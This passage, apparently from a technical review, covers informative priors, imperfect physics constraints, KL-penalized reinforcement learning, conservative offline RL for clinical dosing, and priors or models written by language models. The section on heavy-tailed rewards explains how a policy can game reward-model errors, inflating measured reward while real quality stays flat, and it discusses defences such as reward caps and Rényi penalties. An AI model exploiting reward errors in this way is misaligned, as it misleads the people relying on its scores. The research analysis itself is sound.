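
n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives this result for regressions with an *orthogonal design*, in which the inputs are uncorrelated, so the condition applies to each effect separately.

When s = 1 and t = 0.2, a true offset of 0.5 gives d² − 2t² = 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. The prior then helps only while n is at most 1 / 0.17 ≈ 5.9, or up to five comparisons. If the true offset is 0.28, d² − 2t² = 0.0784 − 0.08, which is slightly negative, so the prior helps at every n.

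| Comparisons | Mean squared error, no prior | With the prior, true offset 0.5 | With the prior, true offset 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.233 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0164 | 0.0095 |

A prior helps at every sample size if its error is less than about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) its stated standard deviation. A poor guess can therefore be useful if the analyst is honest about its uncertainty. With a true offset of 0.5, widening the prior's standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.36 makes it helpful at every n and cuts the estimate's error after five comparisons from 0.18 to 0.12. If the guess was good, with a true offset of 0.05, the same widening raises the error after five comparisons from 0.007 to 0.032, still far below the 0.2 without a prior.

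The harm from an overconfident prior is greatest at moderate sample sizes. With an offset of 0.5 and the narrower prior, the mean squared error at around 37 comparisons is 86% higher than without a prior. After that, the data gradually outweigh the prior and the gap closes.

Even a well-calibrated prior will sometimes be far off. If the true offset is a random draw from the prior, the prior mean will miss it by more than 1.4 standard deviations about 16% of the time. The prior still reduces the estimate's error on average over such draws, whatever the sample size.

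Nobody can apply the condition directly, because d is unknown. An analyst estimating several effects can instead choose the prior width that makes the observed data most probable. Zou and Liu note that in an orthogonal design with at least five effects, this gives a lower total error than using no prior, whatever the true effects are. The estimate of any single effect can still get worse.

### Equations that are slightly wrong

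A physical equation is also prior information, and it too can stop helping as data accumulate. Doumèche (2026), in *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, asks when an imperfect equation lets a system learn an unknown function faster than it could by knowing only that the function is smooth. The answer depends on a threshold:

δₙ = ρ · (σ² / (nρ²))^((s − r) / (2s + d))

The letters s and d have new meanings here:

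- n is the number of observations, and σ is the standard deviation of their noise.
- d is the number of inputs, such as position and time.
- s is the function's smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives it has.
- ρ is a limit on the overall size of the function and those derivatives.
- r is the order of the equation, which is the highest derivative in it.

The *equation error*, δ, measures how much the true function violates the equation over the whole region. If δ is above δₙ, knowing the equation can reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor, so it can't improve the *rate*, the power of n at which the error shrinks. This holds for every method, including neural networks. It also holds for every linear equation with bounded coefficients and for some nonlinear ones, such as Burgers' equation.

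For a function with s = 3, a second-order equation (r = 2), two inputs (d = 2) and ρ = σ = 1, the exponent is (3 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 1/8, so the threshold is n^(−1/8). Ignoring constants, that is about 0.32 for 10,000 observations and 0.1 for 100,000,000. An equation with an error of 0.2 can improve the rate with 10,000 observations but not with 100,000,000. The threshold falls to 0.2 at about 390,000 observations.

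With smoothness alone, the squared error in this example shrinks as n^(−3/4). An exact equation of certain common types, including the wave equation, improves this to about n^(−6/7), as if the function had one fewer input. At 100,000,000 observations, that would make the error about seven times smaller, again ignoring constants.

The proof adds many small bumps to a function, each too small for n noisy observations to detect reliably. An exact equation could rule out most of these bumps, because they bend the function in ways that violate it. But if the true function may also violate the equation by δₙ or more, the bumps can't be distinguished from the equation's own error. More data make smaller bumps detectable, so the threshold δₙ falls as n grows.

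In the thermometer example, an inaccurate prior eventually did harm because the engineer kept giving it the same weight. The theorem describes the best possible methods, which can reduce the equation's weight. Doumèche gives a method that doesn't require knowing the equation error. It fits half the data with many different penalty weights, including zero for the equation, and keeps the weights whose fit best predicts the other half. For the equations that the theory covers, this increases the error by only a constant factor and a small additional term.

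An experiment with the wave equation agrees with the theory. When the equation was exact, adding physics reduced the error to 83% of its value without physics at first, and to less than half as data accumulated. When the equation error was at the threshold for 10,000 observations, adding physics made almost no difference. At a tenth of that equation error, it cut the error by about 20%. Doumèche chose the penalty weights in these comparisons by their test error, so gains on real data are likely to be somewhat smaller.

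A wrong equation with a fixed weight can be much worse than no equation. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict solutions of Burgers' equation from their starting conditions, using the correct equation, no equation, or one of three wrong versions. They also tried adding a second network that learns a correction to the wrong equation.

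| Equation used in training | Error | Error with a learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8% | – |
| None (data only) | 2.1% | – |
| Extra cubic term | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| Term for the flow carrying itself along missing | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Viscosity missing | 6.6% | 1.0% |

With the wrong equations, the error was three to seven times larger than with data alone. In another test, on a chemical reaction with diffusion, a wrong equation produced an error of 161%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The corrected models, in which the network could learn what the equation was missing, did better than data alone, so even a badly wrong equation contained useful information. These are drastic mistakes in simulated problems, though, and an equation with a small error would do less damage.

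### Staying close to a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, the prior can be a policy. Developers often start with a *reference policy* that behaves sensibly, such as a language model trained on human text, and then train it to earn more reward while penalizing it for moving too far away. The objective is:

average reward − b × divergence

The divergence is usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the new policy takes an action with probability p and the reference policy takes it with probability q, the KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

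To find the best policy, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. The objective changes by the difference between the two actions' derivatives, and each derivative is reward − b log(p/q) − b. At the optimum no such move helps, so the derivative must be the same for every action. That makes log(p/q) equal to reward/b plus a constant, and therefore:

p = q · e^(reward/b) / Z

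Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this is Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(reward/b) in place of the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that no other policy scores as high on the objective. The objective equals a constant minus b times the divergence from this policy, so it is highest when that divergence is zero.

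*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that the odds between two actions are the reference odds times e^(difference in reward / b), because Z cancels. Say the reference policy takes a common action 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the common action and 6 for the rare one. With b = 1, the odds of the rare action are (0.01 / 0.99) × e⁵ = 1.5, so the policy takes it 60% of the time. With b = 2, the odds are (0.01 / 0.99) × e^2.5 = 0.12, so the policy takes it 11% of the time.

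If the reward of 6 is correct, the lower penalty is better. The average reward is 4.0 with b = 1 and 1.5 with b = 2, compared with 1.05 for the reference policy. But if the 6 is a mistake and the rare action is worth nothing, the true averages are 0.4 with b = 1 and 0.89 with b = 2, compared with 0.99 for the reference policy. A reward advantage of b multiplies an action's odds by 2.7, so the designer can set b well above the errors expected in the reward.

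Cromwell's rule applies here too. If the reference policy never takes an action, q is zero and no finite reward can make the new policy take it. This is useful if the action is dangerous, but it also rules out a good treatment that nobody has tried.

### Why rare, enormous errors defeat the penalty

A KL penalty works less well if the reward occasionally contains an enormous error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

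For example, suppose the reference policy has a probability of 1/x³ of earning a reward above x. A new policy can behave the same way almost all the time but earn such rewards with probability 10/x. That adds roughly 10 or more to the average reward, however large x is. The table shows the new policy's divergence from the reference policy, and what that divergence would be if the reference policy's probability of a reward above x were only e^(−x), which is a light tail. The last column shows a different measure of divergence.

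| Extreme reward, x | How often the new policy earns it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence by shifting probability toward rarer and more extreme rewards. Raising b doesn't help, because the number Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every b. So no best policy exists, and the penalized objective can rise without limit.

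If the extreme rewards come from errors, the policy's real performance stays about the same as the reference policy's, while its measured reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But they also show that reducing b can raise real quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, and real quality has no upper limit.

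Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which score a language model's answers, and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring for those two models, but both were small. Light-tailed rewards also don't guarantee that the errors are unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. A policy that finds no extreme errors can still exploit ordinary ones, an effect Gao and colleagues measured.

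The simplest fix is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. Another is to replace the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average of p/q under the new policy. In the table, it rises as the rewards get more extreme, so limiting it rules out this strategy. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a limit also bounds the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails. The class doesn't include power laws like 1/x³, but the order-2 version works there too because the variance is finite. In their experiments on rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, Rényi penalties kept the measured reward closer to the real goal than KL penalties did.

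Developers can also avoid training by sampling several answers from the reference policy and returning the highest-scoring one. With 16 samples, this can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before.

### Priors for sparse drug data

Drug modellers often use priors because ordinary patients give few blood samples. Jovanović, Topić Vučenović and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Population Pharmacokinetic Models of Adalimumab*, had 942 measurements from 195 patients with Crohn's disease, all taken just before a dose. Such samples reveal a good deal about how fast the body clears the drug, but little about its *volume of distribution*, which relates the amount of drug in the body to its concentration in the blood. The team therefore took a prior for the volume from a published model and estimated clearance without one. They also used a prior for the effect of antibodies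 against the drug, which only nine patients were known to have.

They tested eight published models on their own patients and took the prior from the one that performed best. This makes the prior less likely to be badly wrong for these patients, but the analysis then uses the same data both to choose the prior and to update it, so the final uncertainty is probably somewhat too small. They did test several strengths of prior, from uninformative to strong.

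The usual alternatives to an informative prior are to fix the uncertain parameters at published values or to fit a simpler model. Fixing a parameter is a hard constraint that breaks Cromwell's rule. *Palbociclib exposure in relation to efficacy and toxicity* (Buijs, Mohmaed Ali and colleagues, 2025) draws on at most two samples from each of 366 patients with breast cancer. Earlier models based on sparse data from everyday care had treated the body as one compartment, while models based on clinical trials had needed two. With a prior from an earlier two-compartment model, the team could keep the second compartment and still estimate its parameters.

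Buijs and colleagues note that when a parameter has such a prior, analysts can't use the new data to test what influences it, for example, whether it differs between capsules and tablets. They also chose not to predict each patient's peak concentration, because with so few samples the predictions would mostly have repeated the population average.

The software for these analyses implements priors as penalties. *Scaling Approaches for Pediatric Dose Selection*, which used an adult model of a migraine drug as the prior for children, describes the prior as a constraint on a maximum-likelihood fit. *Model-Predicted Impact of ECG Monitoring Strategies During Bedaquiline Treatment*, about a tuberculosis drug, used normal priors for the typical values and an inverse-Wishart prior, whose strength depends on its degrees of freedom, for the variability between patients. Chan Kwong, Calvier and colleagues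 (2020) give general advice in *Prior information for population pharmacokinetic and pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic analysis*.

Priors can also affect whether a drug reaches the market. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated gut infections. The trial's main analysis formally incorporated data from an earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. The guidance also describes two diabetes drugs for which supporting analyses used adult results as prior information for children. FDA reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, although it progresses differently.

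### Priors that give way when the data disagree

Results in adults can be poor predictors of results in children. A *robust mixture prior* allows for this by combining an informative prior with a vague one. In a made-up example, the informative prior comes from adult trials of a drug and has a mean reduction of 0.8 points in a measure of blood sugar, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst weights this prior at 80% and gives the other 20% to a normal prior with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1. A small trial in children then estimates the effect with a standard error of 0.2.

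Bayes' rule updates each part separately. It also changes their weights, according to how well each part predicted the children's result.

| Effect in the children's trial | Estimate with the informative prior alone | Final weight of the informative part | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 94% | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 63% | 0.56 |
| 0.0 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.05 |

With the informative prior alone, the estimate always moves one-fifth of the way from 0.8 to the new result, so a trial that found no effect still leads to an estimate of 0.64. The mixture gives nearly the same estimate as the informative prior when the two sources agree, and mostly follows the children's data when they strongly disagree. When they disagree moderately, the posterior can have two peaks, and an average such as 0.56 may not describe either peak well.

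Widening the vague part to be more open-minded can make the mixture rely more on the adult data. If the analyst widens it from 1 to 10, the informative part's final weight in the last row rises from 4% to 23%, and the estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.15. This happens because a very vague prior spreads its probability over so many values that it predicts any particular result badly.

Zou and Liu compared a robust mixture with a hard gate, which uses the informative prior only if it is close enough to an initial estimate from the data. They tested both on 18 regression problems, with priors supplied by a language model. The mixture's prediction error was at most 7.5% above that of the best choice in hindsight, compared with up to 13.9% for the gate. On one problem, large true effects made the gate's threshold for "close enough" too lenient, so it accepted a prior that did substantial harm.

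An analyst can also check for *prior-data conflict* before combining the prior with the data, by calculating how surprising the data would be if the prior were right. In the example, the prior and the trial have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, so the trial's result should vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. A result of 0.7 is 0.4 standard deviations away, which is unremarkable. A result of 0.3 is 2.2 away, and a result of 0.0 is 3.6 away, which would happen by chance in about one in 3,000 trials. The check doesn't show whether the adult data are irrelevant to children, the children's trial went wrong, or the model is mistaken.

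The check is least likely to detect a wrong prior when the data contain little information, which is also when the prior most affects the estimate. If the children's trial had a standard error of 1, a result of zero would be only 0.8 standard deviations from the prior's prediction, so the check would find no conflict. The final estimate would be 0.79 and would come almost entirely from the adult data. Similarly, samples taken just before each dose in the adalimumab study contain so little information about the volume that they could hardly contradict its prior. The analyst can at least show this by reporting the prior and posterior side by side. If they are nearly the same, as with the battery's energy balance, the estimate comes from the prior, and testing the prior requires different data, such as blood samples taken soon after a dose of adalimumab.

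## Plausibility judgments learned from data or taken from language models

People wrote most of the constraints, penalties and priors described so far. Writing them takes time, and nobody can list in advance every way a recommendation might be absurd. A *learned plausibility judgment* comes instead from a model trained on records of what professionals did, or from a language model trained on much of what people have written about a field.

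### Staying close to what clinicians did

Hospitals can't let a program experiment freely on patients, so researchers usually train it on past records, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Many methods estimate a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, meaning the total reward from taking that action and then following the best policy. If an action earned reward r and led to a new situation, Q-learning moves its Q-value toward this target:

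r + γ · (the highest Q-value of any action in the new situation)

Picking the action with the highest estimated value favors overestimates, a problem called the optimizer's curse. If doctors almost never gave a certain dose, its Q-value is little more than a guess, and the program will choose the dose whenever the guess is too high. An offline program can't discover the mistake by trying the dose. *ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026), which presents a simulator for Alzheimer's treatment, describes this *extrapolation error* as the main way offline reinforcement learning fails.

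*Batch-constrained Q-learning* uses a hard constraint learned from data, considering only actions that the records support. One version drops any action that clinicians chose less than, say, 30% as often as their most common choice for similar patients. If they gave 90% of these patients a standard dose and 10% a high dose, the high dose is only 11% as common, so the program can't recommend it.

*Conservative Q-learning* uses a penalty instead. Training minimizes the average of this expression over the recorded decisions:

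½(Q(s, a) − target)² + α · (log Σ e^Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action the clinician took, and the sum runs over every possible action a′. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value. The penalty therefore lowers high Q-values in general and raises those of the actions clinicians chose. α sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single decision with no later consequences, setting the derivatives to zero gives:

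Q = average recorded reward − α · (p/q − 1)

In this formula, q is the share of clinicians who chose the action, and p is e^Q for that action divided by the sum of e^Q over all actions. Suppose the average reward was 5 with the standard dose and 6 with the high dose. With α = 1, the Q-values are 5.2 and 4.2, so the program recommends the standard dose although the high dose did better. The table shows how much better the high dose must do before the program recommends it.

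| Share of clinicians who gave the high dose | Extra reward it needs, with α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 49.5 |

These thresholds are the same for a hundred patients as for a million. Unlike the influence of a normal prior, the penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate unless the designer lowers α.

### When imitation helps and when it doesn't

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) built simulated sepsis patients from intensive care records and compared ordinary Q-learning with a "guarded" conservative version, which adds protection against overestimates where data are thin. The table shows results for ten test patients. The score measures organ failure, so lower is better, and high lactate is a danger sign.

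| Policy | Organ-failure score at 96 hours | Time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one policy for everybody | 9.3 | 79% |
| Conservative, one policy for everybody | 7.1 | 90% |
| Ordinary, one policy per patient | 7.8 | 84% |
| Conservative, one policy per patient | 5.8 | 99.9% |
| Policy that generated the training data | 5.2 | 100% |

The conservative method did better in both comparisons, but it didn't match the policy it learned from. That policy was an unusually good one to imitate because the researchers had trained it by trial and error on the simulated patients, an advantage clinicians don't have.

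In the sepsis records that Festor and colleagues studied, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. If that was neglect, a policy that stays close to the doctors' decisions will repeat it. Brady and Yeh note that constraining a policy to prevent strange recommendations also limits how much it can improve on past practice. An action may be rare because it is dangerous, new, expensive or out of fashion, and the penalty is the same in each case.

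One alternative is to learn a simulator from the records and penalize actions whose results it can't predict reliably. A policy can then choose a rare treatment if its effects are predictable. *ALPACA* has a cruder safeguard that ends a simulation with zero reward if any measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data. This stops a policy from gaining reward through the simulator's errors, although it would also end the simulation of a realistic but extraordinary recovery.

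### Inferring unwritten rules

Doctors follow many rules that nobody has written down. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to learn from an expert's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward that the expert pursues. *Inverse constraint learning*, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, takes the reward as known and infers the limits that the expert respects.

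The software trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint. It then looks for the cost function that best separates this policy from the expert, meaning the one that maximizes:

average cost of the policy's behaviour − average cost of the expert's behaviour

If the policy earns extra reward by giving huge doses that the expert never gives, the software penalizes those doses. It then retrains the policy and repeats the process.

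A common version assumes that experts choose a permitted course of treatment with probability proportional to e^reward. Suppose three treatments have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and five doctors all choose the second. Without any constraint, each doctor would choose the third treatment 67% of the time, and all five would avoid it only 0.4% of the time, so some unwritten rule probably counts against it. The evidence against the first treatment is much weaker, because with the third ruled out, all five doctors would avoid the first by chance 21% of the time.

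Maximum likelihood still rules out both, because excluding any action that nobody took always makes the recorded choices more probable. The designer must therefore limit how much the method can exclude. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe the task as balancing caution against high-reward behaviour that might include unsafe steps.

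*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applied the idea to sepsis. An existing reinforcement learning method recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute 7.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for doctors. The researchers trained a model to imitate the records, then prompted it with an unrealistically high target reward so that it would generate reckless treatment. They then trained a cost function, which takes each patient's history into account, to give high values to the generated treatment and low values to the doctors'.

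A policy trained with this learned cost never gave a dose above 0.75. A policy trained with a hand-written cost also stayed within that limit, but only because it never gave the drug. Fang and colleagues consider the learned cost less extreme, but the highest dose under it was 0.11. Typical doses range from 0.1 to 0.2, so this policy may also leave many patients undertreated. The paper reports that the method's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.13 (root mean square), compared with 0.32 for a policy of giving no drug. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 could not produce a difference that large, so the two results must come from different policies or scales.

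To estimate the effect on survival, the researchers took equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, then selected the half whose treatment was closest to the policy's recommendations. With their best algorithm, 60.0% of the selected patients had survived when the policy used the learned cost, compared with 58.9% for no cost, 57.8% for the hand-written cost and 56.4% for a cost written by a language model. With another algorithm, the language model's cost gave the highest survival rate. These small differences don't establish a benefit. Patients with milder illness need less of the drug and survive more often, so a low-dose policy will resemble the treatment of survivors even if it doesn't improve survival.

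### Asking a language model for a prior

When few records exist, past behaviour is of little use and an informative prior matters most. Language models can supply such a prior in minutes. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked language models to guess a mean and standard deviation for the effect of each input in a simple regression. They repeated the question with 100 rephrased prompts and mixed the answers into a single prior.

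One test used private data, which the language models can't have seen in training, on urinary infections in 78 people with dementia. With the elicited priors, the regression reached its best accuracy after about 15 labelled examples, about 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard prior. Doctors could also add knowledge in ordinary sentences, for example that people with an infection use the bathroom more often, and the priors shifted accordingly.

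*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on a study of heart disease and another of concrete strength. The models gave the right direction for every effect, but their priors were often too narrow. For heart disease, each model gave a more informative and a less informative set of priors, and assigned 60% to 65% confidence to the more informative set. For two of the three models, that set agreed less well with the data than the less informative one.

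### The audit by Zou and Liu

Zou and Liu tested such priors under stricter conditions. They asked for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each effect, then used the answers as priors in regressions with as few as 20 observations. They mainly compared these priors with the best of several centred on zero, including some whose width is estimated from the data.

This is a harder test than *AutoElicit*'s, whose only baseline was a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a diabetes data set with 20 observations, a prior from Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the prediction error by 13% compared with that baseline, but by less than 1% compared with the best zero-centred prior. Some of *AutoElicit*'s gains may therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline.

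The audit used six main data sets. One contains 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the language models to have memorized. On this data set, the prior from the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced the error by 5.8% with 20 observations, but the gain had disappeared by 100. In another data set, the true effects were drawn at random so that the language models' knowledge would be misleading.

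The researchers also wrote down a rule for choosing further problems before they retrieved any. With 20 observations on each of the 18 problems, the prior from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had these effects:

| Result | Problems | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 6 | 1.7% to 7.4% lower |
| About even | 8 | 1.2% lower to 3.7% higher |
| Hurt | 4 | 8.8% to 57% higher |

The losses were much larger than the gains. Two of the four harmful cases were artificial data sets whose descriptions didn't match the process that generated the numbers, a mismatch that should be rarer in practice. A stronger language model might also do better, since the audit tried the frontier model on only five of the main data sets.

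### Why 20 answers are no better than one

Averaging many guesses helps when their errors are independent. Zou and Liu found that the errors in the language models' means had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, companies and rewordings of the prompt. (Their detailed results include a correlation of 0.89 between the two companies' models.)

If K guesses each have an error variance of v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is:

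v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging 20 guesses cuts the typical error by 78% if their errors are independent, but by only 2.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.95. In the second case, the average is about as accurate as that of 1.05 independent guesses. Consistent with this, the average of 20 answers in the experiment was no closer to the truth than one answer.

Treating the answers as independent makes the problem worse, because the combined prior becomes about 4.5 times narrower but is still centered on the wrong value. *AutoElicit*'s mixture avoids this false precision, but its many rephrasings add little information. Zou and Liu tried a similar method, with 60 answers to 20 rewordings, and the average was still wrong.

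Much of the shared error comes from estimating a variable's effect on its own rather than its effect in a regression with the other variables. Suppose a house's price depends only on its floor area, with an effect of 0.5, and the number of rooms has a correlation of 0.8 with floor area (all in standardized units). The number of rooms then has an effect of 0.4 on its own, but zero in a regression that includes both. The language models tended to give figures like 0.4, and on a data set of Californian houses, such errors made up 97% of the squared error. Neither different prompts nor a mathematical conversion fixed them. On the data with random effects, the errors stayed highly correlated even after the researchers removed this component.

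### Hiding the names and resetting the width

To find out where the useful information came from, the researchers replaced names such as "floor area" with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude then gave every effect a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Gemini gave means at or near zero. The benefit therefore came from the names, although this test can't distinguish understanding from memory.

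Other tests suggest that the models weren't only recalling published regressions. When the researchers used neutral column names for the New York data and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the prior followed the descriptions. In three made-up problems, including one about pressure loss in a pipe, Gemini didn't see the formula but gave the right sign for every effect and exactly zero for irrelevant inputs. The sizes of the effects were less accurate.

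The stated uncertainty was unreliable. Ranges that should have contained 95% of the true effects contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of them, depending on the data set. The researchers therefore tried keeping the language model's means and choosing the width from the data. When the inputs are uncorrelated, the best-fitting width has a simple formula:

width² = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the stated means − noise variance of the estimates

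If the typical gap is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the width is √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4. If the difference under the root is negative, the width is set to zero and the stated means become the final estimates.

On the data with random effects, resetting the width cut the harm relative to the standard prior to about a quarter of its size. The worst of the original six external problems improved from 17.5% above the best competitor's error to 4.3% above it. Resetting did slightly worse on three data sets where the means were useful, with the language model's own widths giving errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower. That small loss is worth accepting when an analyst can't check the means.

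### Three chatbots and 28 patients

Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*. They compared two radiotherapy schedules in 28 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each proposed a prior for the *hazard ratio*, the risk of dying on the shorter schedule divided by the risk on the conventional one. A radiation oncologist judged the priors sensible, and the final estimates were nearly identical.

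That agreement is suspicious. With Grok's very vague prior, the estimated ratio was 2.76, with a 95% range of about 1 to 10. Combining that result with the chatbots' informative priors, with the precision weighting from the clearance example, should give answers quite different from the paper's.

| Source of prior | Prior median | Approximate expected estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
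| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 1.7 | 2.74 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2.68 |
| Grok | 1.07 | 1.1 | 2.71 |

Grok's prior is so narrow that data from 28 patients could hardly change it. The software probably didn't apply the informative priors as described. The study is therefore evidence that chatbots can quickly propose priors a specialist accepts, but not that those priors improved the analysis. Evans and colleagues also find it reassuring that the chatbots agreed more closely than human experts usually do, but three similar answers may provide little more evidence than one, given the shared errors that Zou and Liu measured.

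### Letting a language model write the whole model

A language model can also propose the structure of a statistical model. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asked one to write 1,024 statistical models for the same plain-language problem. Software fitted each model and weighted its predictions by its *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under that model, averaged over its prior. Structures that the language model wrote more often also had more influence on the combined predictions.

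In one problem, it had rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. A plain average of the models gave a 57% chance of rain the next day. The weighted average gave 79%, because one model that allowed for rainy spells had most of the weight. But the data can only shift weight among the models on the list. On a harder problem about gold in a metal rod, about 1% or fewer of the proposed models ran.

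*PKGPT* (Kwack, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model more control. The system writes code for a drug-concentration model, runs it in standard software, reads the results and revises the code. The table compares the system's fit with a human expert's, using a score based on minus twice the log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Drug | Human expert | PKGPT, selected run | PKGPT, other two runs |
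|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 294 | 484 | 1,209 and 1,621 |
| Theophylline | 133 | 166 | 180 and 898 |
| Tobramycin | 173 | 162 | 208 and 178 |

PKGPT beat the expert's score only for tobramycin, an antibiotic, and that model was implausible. It put the drug's volume of distribution in the outer tissues at 149 litres, compared with the expert's estimate of 13.2 and a normal range of 10 to 15. PKGPT grades each model from 0 to 100 on convergence, precision and three other statistical qualities, but not on whether the estimates are physiologically plausible. Kwack and colleagues point out that changing the weights of these five qualities can't solve this. They propose adding a plausibility score, limits for each class of drug, informative priors and mandatory expert review of suspicious models.

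Background knowledge can add good candidates as well as remove bad ones, as the warfarin result shows. The expert included body weight and a delay before absorption because pharmacologists expect both to matter. PKGPT included neither, and this difference largely explains why the expert's model fit much better.

### When language models check the work

In PKGPT, the human who receives the model judges its plausibility. *Large-Language-Model–Guided Discovery of Population Pharmacokinetic Structural Models* (Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues, 2026 conference abstract) describes a system that gives more of this work to language models. One agent proposes models, standard software fits them, a second agent examines the fit and the parameter values, and a third picks the best model and explains why. In the main tests, all three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

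The system found the correct structure in seven of ten simulated data sets, with the same result in each of five runs. It was right on all four one-compartment drugs but only three of the six more complex ones. With a stronger language model and better diagnostics, it found the correct structure in two of the three data sets it had missed, so the error rate should fall as language models improve.

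The remaining failure involved paclitaxel, a cancer drug whose elimination from the simulated body was saturable. The agent concluded that "nonlinear elimination is not supported by the data". The data couldn't settle the question, but the agent mistook this for evidence that elimination was not saturable. Its confident explanation could easily persuade a user who didn't know the answer.

On real data, the system matched the published model for only one drug of four. The mismatches aren't necessarily all failures, because its models for theophylline and warfarin fit considerably better than the published ones, even after BIC's penalty for extra parameters. For the cancer drug irinotecan, it chose a model with one compartment where the published model has three, but it found the published model once the prompt included the drug's name. As in Zou and Liu's test with hidden names, the useful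 knowledge depended on having the name, and the system may have remembered the published answer.

### Learned judgments compared with written rules

A written rule covers only the problems its author foresaw. PKGPT had no rule about volumes in the outer tissues, so it accepted a volume of 149 litres. Learned judgments cover much more, but they cover new or unusual cases least well. For example, conservative Q-learning has little data to learn from where doctors rarely acted, and a language model can infer little about a column named "feature_1".

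Neither approach reliably gives probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true (*calibration*). A limit of 30 litres includes no probability, and the strength of a conservative penalty isn't one. A language model's prior does include a probability, but an analyst should reset the prior's width from the data where possible.

Written rules are the easiest to audit, because a pharmacologist can read a limit of 30 litres and object to it. The mean and standard deviation of an elicited prior are nearly as easy to read, but they may not describe how the language model makes predictions. When Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 predict outcomes directly, its predictions implied priors that differed from the ones it had stated and were less informative. This mismatch matters less once the stated prior is used in an ordinary regression, where anyone can see its effect. A cost function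 inside a neural network is harder to check. Fang and colleagues plotted theirs against vital signs and found that it rose as patients got sicker, which could mean that it detects severe illness as much as bad decisions.

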